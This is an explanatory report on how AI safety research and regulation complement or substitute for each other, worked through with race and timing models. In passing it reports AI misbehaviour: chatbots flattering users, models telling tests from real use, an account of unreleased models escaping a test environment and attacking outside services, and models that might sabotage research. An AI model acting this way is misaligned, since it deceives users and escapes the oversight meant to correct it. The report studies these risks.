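# How technical AI safety research and AI regulation work together when timelines are uncertain

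## What safety research and regulation each do, and why timing matters

Technical AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, understand how they work internally, and test what they can and will do. AI regulation means binding public rules on developing or using AI, with someone to enforce them, so a company's voluntary pledge doesn't count. Both now focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

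Neither researchers nor regulators have a blueprint against which to check a modern AI model. Engineers train the model on a great deal of data rather than writing it line by line, and the result can have trillions of numerical components. Most of what goes on inside is inscrutable even to the people who trained it, as Bengio noted in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Developers therefore have to run experiments to find out whether a model is safe, and regulators have to rely on those experiments or run others.

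### What safety researchers produce

Alignment research tries to make a model act on its developer's goals. Usually, people write examples of good answers or rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model further on that feedback. This changes the model itself, so that a chatbot might, for example, decline to explain how to make a poison. The method has two known weaknesses. First, people may approve of answers that don't benefit them, and several widely used chatbots have learned to match their stated views to the user's, whether or not those views are true. Second, a model that behaves well in training may not do so in new settings. Bengio cites work in which chatbots took harmful actions more often in languages that were scarce in their training data.

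Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its answers. One practical result is a detector that uses the numbers a model computes while producing an answer to flag when a user seems to be seeking a dangerous capability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind team's plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) include such detectors among their ways of monitoring a model in use. They treat interpretability as a way to strengthen other safeguards, and their plan does not depend on it.

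An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To check for a dangerous capability, Shah and colleagues write tasks that represent the harmful work, score the model, and compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance. A low score supports the argument that the model could not do the harm even if someone asked it to. A high score means the developer must add safeguards. A "red team", a group whose job is to attack the system, then tries to bypass them. Another type of evaluation, the uplift study, compares how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help.

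An evaluation makes a model safer only if someone acts on its findings. Developers sometimes do this on their own initiative. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The report also warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

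Developers can use results like these in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a weak model, the case can be short because developers can show that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm. For a strong model, they have to show that the safeguards hold. Shah and colleagues concede that red teams can measure how hard a safeguard is to break but cannot yet turn that into a level of overall risk.

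### What a regulator has to know

The main forms of regulation differ in how much a regulator must know about a model before using them. Limits on computing power require the least, because the regulator only needs to know how many arithmetic operations went into training, not what the model does. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains why such a count is practical. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres. The hardware's owner can also stop others from using it, and the chips come through a concentrated supply chain. The EU's AI Act already attaches duties to general models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one of the thresholds that Kumar and Manning examined in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

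The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for its danger, though, and the relationship between the two changes as algorithms improve. Bengio put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at 1.5 to 3 times. At those rates, after three years, a training run of fixed size achieves what would have taken about 3 to 27 times as much computing at the start. Somebody therefore has to keep testing models to know where the threshold should be.

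Rules on what a company uses its computing power *for* are even more demanding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed that frontier developers devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps a quarter, to safety research. An auditor would then have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the group's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that most projects are probably a mix of both. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results, so that their competitors also benefit from any capability gains from this research.

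Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or hand over what it knows, such as its plan for managing risks or its test results. The regulator must know enough to spot a false or incomplete account. The developer can disclose only what it has found out, so these rules are of little use where no good test exists. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated risk plans in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary then, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

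Incident reporting works only if someone notices a failure and traces it to a model. Some failures are easy to notice. In a report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A model that gave wrong answers convincing enough to survive human checking would leave no such evidence, so a regulator who received no reports could not tell whether the model was safe or its failures had gone unnoticed.

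Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so a court must connect the harm to somebody's decision or mistake. Bengio says this is difficult because data suppliers, model trainers and the firms that deploy a model all contribute to the result, the details are often trade secrets, and a model may do things that nobody programmed or intended.

Mandatory testing before release is only as good as the tests, so a regulator must know which laboratory results predict how a system will behave once the public uses it. Aviation and medical-device regulators handle a similar problem by requiring the manufacturer to submit a safety case. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information, but Bengio points out that the regulator still needs the expertise to judge the safety case.

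The power to block a release requires all of this and a decision about how much risk is too much. Some nuclear regulators set a numerical limit, requiring plant operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the site below one in a million. Bengio judged in 2024 that quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI was at too early a stage to support such guarantees. A risk ceiling, which caps the monthly chance of catastrophe a developer may create, would for now have to rely on the pooled judgement of outside assessors, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

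Safety researchers produce most of what a regulator would need to use the stronger powers. A government could cap computing power now using chip counts, but to competently refuse to approve a particular model, it would need evaluations that someone had already developed and checked.

### Timelines and takeoff

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The same group of experts can give dates decades apart when a survey defines that level differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses fairly concrete milestones. An "Automated Coder" could replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The time between these two milestones is the takeoff period.

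Timelines affect how long researchers and lawmakers have to prepare, while the length of takeoff affects how long they will have to notice and correct mistakes once the most powerful systems start to arrive. A late arrival with a short takeoff could be harder to manage than an early arrival with a long one.

The pace of AI progress is hard to predict because AI systems increasingly do AI research. This research requires software engineering, to build and run experiments, and what forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running and learn from them. Automating the software engineering speeds up a project until it runs short of computing power for its experiments. After that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pace depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less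 time than the last. Outcomes in the project's simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more computing power is available.

Suppose, as an invented example, that capability has to double ten times and the first doubling takes eight months. All ten doublings take about two and a half years if each takes 25% less time than the one before, but about 22 years if each takes 25% more. Yet the second doubling would take six months in the fast case and ten in the slow one, a difference that an observer with noisy measurements could easily miss.

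There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the "time horizon" of AI agents, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans. In their model, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power, so progress slows if investment in chips does. But the model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own progress through better software alone, which is the point in dispute. Measurements have not settled the matter. In August 2026, IFP found a faster recent trend in Anthropic's own benchmarks but not in those of the research organisation Epoch AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecast of fully automated AI research into 2027 because of a new estimate from the evaluator METR.

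Uncertainty about timelines affects safety research and regulation differently. A research team can choose methods that suit a short deadline. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they favour safeguards that fit into today's training process over approaches that might give firmer guarantees but come too late. A legislature has less room to hedge. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Bengio had earlier noted that the market moves so fast that a regulatory fix can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

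### How the question arose

The 2024 interim report is an early official statement that safety research and regulation belong together. Its 75 contributors, including experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, covered only technical measures. But they opened their chapter on reducing risk by calling political, legal and social measures "equally important" and the technical and nontechnical sides "highly intertwined". They made this point in a few sentences about scope, offered no evidence for it, and did not specify which side depends on the other.

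Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, argued that containing catastrophic risks will take technical invention beyond the best current models, and that regulation is needed to give companies a reason to pay for it. Shah and colleagues, who worked at a frontier developer, wanted common standards so that competition would not drive safety down. They also argued that if researchers learn to align a model to any target they choose, governments can hold models to rules too vague to write as code. By the summer of 2026 the argument had turned to pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier capabilities by rule or agreement. More than 1,100 AI company employees asked Washington to prepare for it, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). China dismissed it as a "Cold War tactic", as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.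 Kokotajlo's case for going slower, as summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, includes "buying time to solve alignment", and on that reasoning the value of a pacing rule depends on what researchers do with the time.

This report tests whether safety research and regulation are complements, meaning that more of one makes adding to the other more valuable. They might not be if, for example, researchers found a cheap and reliable alignment method that every developer adopted, because regulation would then have less left to prevent. The answer could also depend on the pace of progress. Under a fast takeoff, a law might take effect too late for the models it was meant to cover. If progress is slow, regulators might spend years enforcing tests that researchers have abandoned. Nobody knows which pace to expect, so advice that is sound under only one of them is risky.

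Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Arguments and models of competing developers can show that each effort needs the other under given assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Mathematical models of timing can be used to calculate how fast to proceed for any given guess about how much safety research helps. The histories of cars, aircraft, drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals provide decades of real outcomes, but those technologies did not help design their own successors. Forecasts are a better guide to how much informed people disagree than to any particular date. Experiments on evaluations can show whether a test measures what lawmakers assume it measures. The record of existing laws and company conduct shows what people do when safety takes money or time, but it covers only a few years and can't be compared with what would have happened without the laws.

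## Arguments and race models: when each needs the other

Safety research and regulation can be complements or substitutes, depending on how they combine to prevent a given harm. When they are substitutes, more of one lowers the value of adding to the other.

Suppose a dangerous kind of model will be safe only if researchers find a safety method that works and a rule gets developers to use it. Call the chance of finding the method r and the chance of getting it used g. If the two are independent, the chance of safety is r × g. Suppose extra research raises r from 0.4 to 0.6. When g is 0.2, the chance of safety rises from 0.08 to 0.12, a gain of 0.04. When g is 0.8, it rises from 0.32 to 0.48, a gain of 0.16. The same research improves the chance of safety four times as much when the rule is likely to work, so research and regulation are complements.

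If instead either research or the rule would be enough alone, safety fails only when both fail, so the chance of safety is r + g − rg. The same extra research adds 0.16 to that chance when g is 0.2, but only 0.04 when g is 0.8. The two are substitutes in this case, so a government that trusts its rule has less reason to pay for research.

Evaluations and the laws that require them fit the multiplying case, since a good test and a duty to run it are each useless without the other. The same is true of safety cases and the power to block a release. Pure substitutes are harder to find. One example is a cap on computing power that prevents anyone from training a certain model, and an alignment method that would have made that model harmless. As long as the cap holds, the method isn't needed for that model.

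### The cost of building AI safely

Developers adopt some safety methods without any law requiring them, and which ones they adopt depends largely on the alignment tax, also called the safety tax. Alignment researchers use these terms for what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* explains that the tax can be a later release, a bigger bill or a weaker product. It credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the popularity of the term to Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers. The forum writers markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero. If it is total, aligning a system makes it useless, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and no AI.

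Christiano divided the work accordingly, as the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises it. Some people try to reduce the tax, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align. Others try to get the tax paid, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. Regulation is one way of getting it paid. Inside a developer, Shah and colleagues want to reduce the tax by improving the performance of safe designs, and to measure what remains of it on realistic tasks. For example, a model that reasons in text people can read is easier to supervise, but it may perform worse than one that does not.

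This division sounds like a case of complements, but only part of it is. Let v be the chance that developers use a working method of their own accord. The chance of safety becomes r × (v + (1 − v)g), because the rule matters only where developers would otherwise have refused. Take r as 0.6. If the method is expensive and v is 0.2, strengthening the rule from g = 0.2 to g = 0.8 adds 0.29 to the chance of safety. If researchers make the method so cheap that v is 0.9, the same strengthening adds less than 0.04. So research that discovers a method makes regulation more valuable, while research that makes a known method cheaper leaves regulation less to do. (A cheaper method may also make a law easier to pass, since companies have less to lose from it. The formula leaves that out.)

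David Manheim made a broader case for complements in a reply to David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who favours halting AI development. He argues that researchers supply measurements, definitions and tools, regulators get companies to use them, and treaties address each country's temptation to defect. Different harms also call for different levels of government. Countries have little reason to harmonise their laws on fraud or discrimination, but no country can end an international race by regulating only its own companies. Domestic rules still help because a treaty can use the same audit standards and enforcement staff. Manheim claims only that research, regulation and treaties *can* be complements, and he grants that some research may not reduce risk and some regulation may be useless. If the effects of research and regulation multiply, a useless rule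 leaves even excellent research with no effect.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

Competition is the usual reason for expecting developers to skip safety measures. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of this that later work has built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

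When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But disaster is now more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it also loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

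With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, that chance is 80%. With two teams it is 50%. With five teams, either halving the enmity or doubling μ lowers it to 60%. A large μ means that skill matters much more than recklessness, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards technical approaches with a large μ. They also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams to reduce enmity or the number of teams.

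According to the formula, regulation can either complement research that raises μ or replace it, depending on the form the regulation takes. At full enmity, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 lifts the safety level of five teams from 0.2 to 0.3. If an agreement has already halved their enmity, the same research lifts it from 0.4 to 0.6, which is twice the gain. Suppose instead that a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.9 and every team obeys it. All five give up the same amount of speed, so none loses its place in the race, and the chance of disaster drops to 10%. Raising μ to 1.5 then changes nothing, because the teams would still choose a level below 0.9 if the law allowed it.

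The minimum works so well in their model because Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team willing to go slowly can achieve total safety. If nobody knows how to build a safe system, a legal minimum of 0.9 cannot produce one.

### Safety gains spent on going faster

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors modeled what developers do when research makes safety easier to achieve. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of their model. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, presents the problem as a puzzle in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the puzzle, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and every company learns the method, but several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

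The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A company can use a safety improvement to lower its risk at the same performance, or it can raise performance until the risk is back where it was. Rivals make the second option more attractive. Compensation stops only where more performance is prohibitively expensive, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Modest safety research therefore does the most good among companies that care nothing for safety, because they are already at the boundary and any safety improvement lowers their risk. Companies that have been limiting performance to stay safe may respond to a small improvement by raising it.

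This can happen without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single developer who chooses how capable a system to build after others have done the safety work. If S is the amount of safety work and C the capability, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The developer's payoff is C + k if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe, so k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Multiplying the payoff by the chance of survival and maximising gives C = S − k, so the developer adds one unit of capability for each extra unit of safety work.

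Let k be 1. When S is 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is about 61%. If researchers double S to 4, the developer chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. If a rule caps C at 1, the same doubling of safety work raises the chance from 61% to 78%. The cap and the research are very strong complements here, because the cap makes the additional research beneficial instead of harmful.

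The result depends on the survival formula and on the developer holding back. One commenter on the essay doubted that AI companies are holding back. If they are going nearly as fast as they can, they have little restraint to relax, so safety work reduces risk without speeding them up much. The essay's author largely agreed, but expected compensation to grow once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work gives developers a shared picture of the danger, which matters because the developer who presses ahead is likely to be the one least worried about it.

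In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), competing states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If they are avoiding the riskiest versions, efforts to make those versions safer do less good than expected or even increase the danger. In a hypothetical example, a state can deploy a cautious system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and it prefers the cautious one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10%. The state decides that the extra power is now worth it, so its risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%.

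Stafford and his co-authors also found that a highly hostile state close behind the leader will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, while a weaker or less hostile one waits until it has caught up. There is some behavioural evidence for the gambling. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a stylised game are very different from a company's board, but they did react to their position as well as the odds.

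Governments can also influence the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, more capable systems are harder to make safe, and a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by θ%. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, a tax that reduces spending makes the race safer when θ is above 1 and more dangerous when θ is below 1. For example, doubling all spending lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 30% if θ is 2, but raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5.

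Technical research can move θ across that threshold and turn a useful tax into a harmful one. A regulator who taxes computing power therefore has to keep asking researchers how hard the newest systems are to make safe. Subsidies also have a threshold in this model. A very large subsidy to one company puts its rivals out of contention and leaves that company free to be careful, but a small one can intensify the race and lower safety.

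### Racing laboratories and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race among three laboratories. The main numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power goes to capability research. A further 5% goes to safety research, which lowers the hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) at every later stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

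Delay gives safety researchers more time to work. Gan adds up the monthly hazards and asks how much one more month of delay must lower the total before a laboratory accepts it. If all three laboratories act together, a cut of 0.25 percentage points makes up for getting the money later. A laboratory deciding alone needs a cut of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. This triples the required cut from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The remaining 7.5 points or so make up for the prize it might lose.

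A rule that bound all three laboratories to the best common pace would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one laboratory adopted that pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model the signatories would race as before.

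Risk compensation appears here too, but only partially. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the chance back up to 66%. Across Gan's cases with more productive research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The next table compares the race with the common rule at different levels of productivity.

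| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule | Reduction from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89.1% | 7.4% | 81.7 points |
| 1 | 75.0% | 5.8% | 69.2 points |
| 1.25 | 66.1% | 4.9% | 61.2 points |
| 1.5 | 59.1% | 4.3% | 54.8 points |
| 2 | 44.0% | 3.5% | 40.5 points |

Over this range, better research makes the rule less valuable, so the two are substitutes. Doubling research productivity removes 31 points of risk from a race but only about 2 from an industry that already follows the rule. This conclusion depends on measuring risk in absolute terms, since both risks fall by about the same proportion, 40%.

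When safety research achieves little, the relationship reverses. If it achieves nothing, slowing down only prolongs exposure to the same danger, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow anyone. A speed limit is worth having only if safety research is making progress, and it becomes less useful if that research is very successful. Separate models of timing cover how to choose a speed without knowing how productive the research will be.

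Gan's best common rule nearly halts capability research, giving it 0.06% of computing power. The rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points if that chance started at 75%, and by about 21 points if it started at 25%. If politics allowed a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. The model leaves out foreign competitors. Gan also finds that requiring laboratories to publish would work as well as a speed limit if they all released their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them.

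*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives research a more helpful role in restraining a race. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm exceeds the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. Firms that stay exactly at the threshold therefore grow as fast as safety improves, so the faster it improves, the less they give up by not racing.

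Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced. If safety advances at half its top speed, the firms do better by pacing together only when racing carries a hazard of at least 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, a hazard of 2% is enough. At intermediate hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms that would prefer to pace together will still race if each expects the other to. The racing equilibrium remains even when safety advances at close to top speed. Regulators might still be useful in that case by giving each firm reason to expect restraint from the other.

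The two 2026 models differ because Gan's laboratories each fix one research share for the whole takeoff period, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival who speeds up. The prospect of a response deters firms from cheating, as long as their rivals can see the cheating. When firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, a firm that cheats builds a longer lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes pacing harder to sustain, which is an argument for disclosure rules.

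Armstrong and colleagues found that sharing information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if everything is public. A team that knows it is barely ahead cuts corners to stay there, and the game ends before its rival can respond. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Jensen and colleagues summarise earlier work by the same three researchers as finding that publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Frontier developers release new models often enough to respond to one another, so the case for disclosure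 is currently stronger than the case against it. It would weaken if one company expected its next system to decide the race.

### Safety research that also speeds up AI

Some critics say safety research does harm by making AI more capable, an effect known as capability spillover. The standard example is training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable and more useful to paying customers.

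*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed judging such work by the balance between safety and capabilities. A method that improves both may leave that balance unchanged. In image recognition, for example, more accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A new method therefore counts as safety progress only if it improves anomaly detection by more than its gain in accuracy alone would. Under the proposal, researchers would measure and report both effects.

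*The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the stricter view that they should avoid any work that might advance capabilities. These researchers know the work well, but they also have a stake in the answer because they would have to stop doing such work.

Spillover does the most damage in an unregulated race, where a laboratory can use it to move faster. In the single-developer example, a binding cap on capability would make the spillover harmless, but a cap on computing power would not, because better algorithms can produce more capable models on the same chips. The objection is therefore stronger against research without regulation than against research in general, and it gives regulators a reason to limit what models can do as well as the computing power used to build them.

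### Whether solving alignment would make regulation needless

If a reliable alignment method added no burden for developers, a law requiring it would seem unnecessary. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a market where buyers are unlikely to accept performance without safety. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the heavy burden alignment researchers used to predict looks increasingly unlikely for AI in general.

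*Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) gives two reasons for doubting that alignment research could be enough. Safety is expensive, particularly if it means keeping a human involved in decisions that AI could make faster. It is also a common good, because a company that reduces the risk of human extinction pays the whole cost while other people get nearly all of the benefit. The comparison with cars does not hold here, because buyers can avoid a car that crashes but cannot see a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers.

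Even if most developers adopt the method, one unsafe system may be enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of using it, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Aligning a model with its developer's goals also doesn't help when those goals are harmful. A free and reliable method would greatly reduce the job of regulation, mostly to dealing with holdouts and misuse. The objection holds only if the method is so clearly profitable that every developer adopts it.

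### A halt instead of regulation

Other critics think that safety research cannot succeed in time, so only a halt would help. The best-known organisation to take this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for many years. In the multiplying case, this view means that r is close to zero, so no value of g can help. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had argued more mildly that people who fear a machine would be disastrous should at least consider not building it while its dangers remain unclear.

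Krueger does not think alignment is doomed, but he reaches a similar conclusion in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*. His argument is about what the United States and China would have to verify under an international agreement.

If the agreement permits some AI development, each side needs to know where the other's chips are and what they are computing. A list of approved models would not be enough, because people can use an existing model to automate research, and may be able to break a forbidden task into permitted requests. The two countries must also agree on safety standards. No set of tests can yet show that a model will not "go rogue", and each country would favour tests that suit its own models. Finally, a country that abandons the agreement already has the chips and the models, so its rival may have only days to respond. Krueger instead proposes a treaty that dismantles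 the supply chain for AI chips. A violator would then have to rebuild it, which he expects would leave years for negotiation.

The point about response time is strong, and regulators who rely on audits of existing data centres cannot fully answer it. But Krueger sets aside the difficulty of getting countries to sign. A commenter on the forum version of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* called this lopsided, since breaking an agreement is as political a decision as making one. Krueger replied that one may imagine choosing a policy by magic, but not controlling how people behave afterwards. This is a reasonable way to compare enforcement, but it does not show that a halt is easier overall, because a halt could be simple to police and still very hard to obtain.

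Whether countries would sign a moratorium depends partly on what they would gain by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 and improves its chance of winning, but the improvement shrinks as the technology becomes less predictable. If only one of two equal countries races, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning when the uncertainty parameter is 0.15 and a 52.5% chance when it is 1.5. At the higher uncertainty, the country gives up a good deal of safety for very little advantage, so self-interest might be enough to keep it in a moratorium.

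Another critic of Krueger's essay argued that a ban would push development towards rogue actors and secret projects. Mandatory safety cases, the critic argued, would keep development with visible companies and give them a reason to invest in safety. The critic accepted that nobody can yet assure the safety of AI systems to a high standard, and saw this as a reason to make high standards compulsory.

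The two proposals overlap. A law that forbids releasing a powerful model without a convincing safety case halts releases for as long as nobody can write one, and it halts development too if it also covers training. Krueger himself describes stopping as a form of regulation that would let countries set their other AI rules without fear of losing ground to rivals. Researchers can end the halt under a safety-case law by producing the evidence, whereas a halt imposed by dismantling chip factories would continue until governments agreed to rebuild them. If alignment is impossible, the safety-case law is therefore the weaker protection, since a company might eventually get a bad safety case past its regulator. If alignment only needs more time, either halt could provide it, and the halt's value would depend on how well researchers used that time.

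## Models of timing: how fast to go when the yield of safety research is unknown

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, but anyone who sets a speed limit for AI development has to assume a figure. Economists and philosophers have modeled how the best speed changes with that figure. The most detailed models use numbers from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026.

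### Four ways to slow a developer

The AI Futures Project drafted its proposals in about a week. They contain four options, which it would mostly introduce in order of difficulty.

The easiest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for its own use. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The Project sees this as a stopgap until a government can enforce a measure that lets training resume.

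Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. In the Project's example, a company must use at least 70% to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company may not train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise it could have a "customer" do its research.

Companies would have to publish the work they did with the 25%, so they would gain little by using it for capability research, and an auditor would only need to check that they had published everything. But a company may keep its best code out of experiments that it has to publish, and safety research on outdated code is less useful. The Project therefore suggests starting at about 5%, which is small enough to tolerate even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions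 for secrets such as a model's architecture, and the government would raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety research.

A different kind of rule limits which models companies may use for AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This delays the point at which the models used are capable enough to sabotage the research or secretly shape their successors. The rule has the largest effect when models are improving fast, so people who doubt there will be a fast takeoff lose little by agreeing to it.

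The Project most favours a risk ceiling, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, if a government can carry it out well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could comply by becoming safer instead of slowing down, for example by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to supervise. The Project admits that companies would put pressure on the assessors. A hostile government could also abuse such a rule more easily than a rule based on counting chips. A ceiling of 1% a month is also very lax by the standards of other industries. American aviation regulators, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

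The 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk in Gan's race model come from the Project's worked example. The Project supposes that with safety cases and a ceiling, the United States might cut that risk to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. It puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they learn a good deal from American models and methods. The Project offers the risk figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

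### What a ceiling and a deadline require together

A risk ceiling limits danger, and a one-year lead limits delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise to respect both limits without knowing the productivity of safety research. Gan's model of racing laboratories had three developers, but this one has only one. The rival appears as a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The hazard per month is

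[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the developer's best model, running from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and v is the speed at which F rises. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model that capable. The term k(F) × v is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.7) to S halves the total hazard for the current model and every later one.

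Slowing down therefore adds state hazard, because the developer spends more months at each level of capability. If S stays the same, so does the total step hazard, because capability still rises by the same amount. But slowing down also gives researchers more months to raise S, which lowers both kinds of hazard from then on.

Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guess that a safety-case regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, treating that regime as a one-year pause at the start. For a year of research using 5% of computing power to have that effect, each month must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Moving all computing power into safety research would give researchers 20 times as much, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so they would learn only 2.74 times as fast. At that rate, they would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard.

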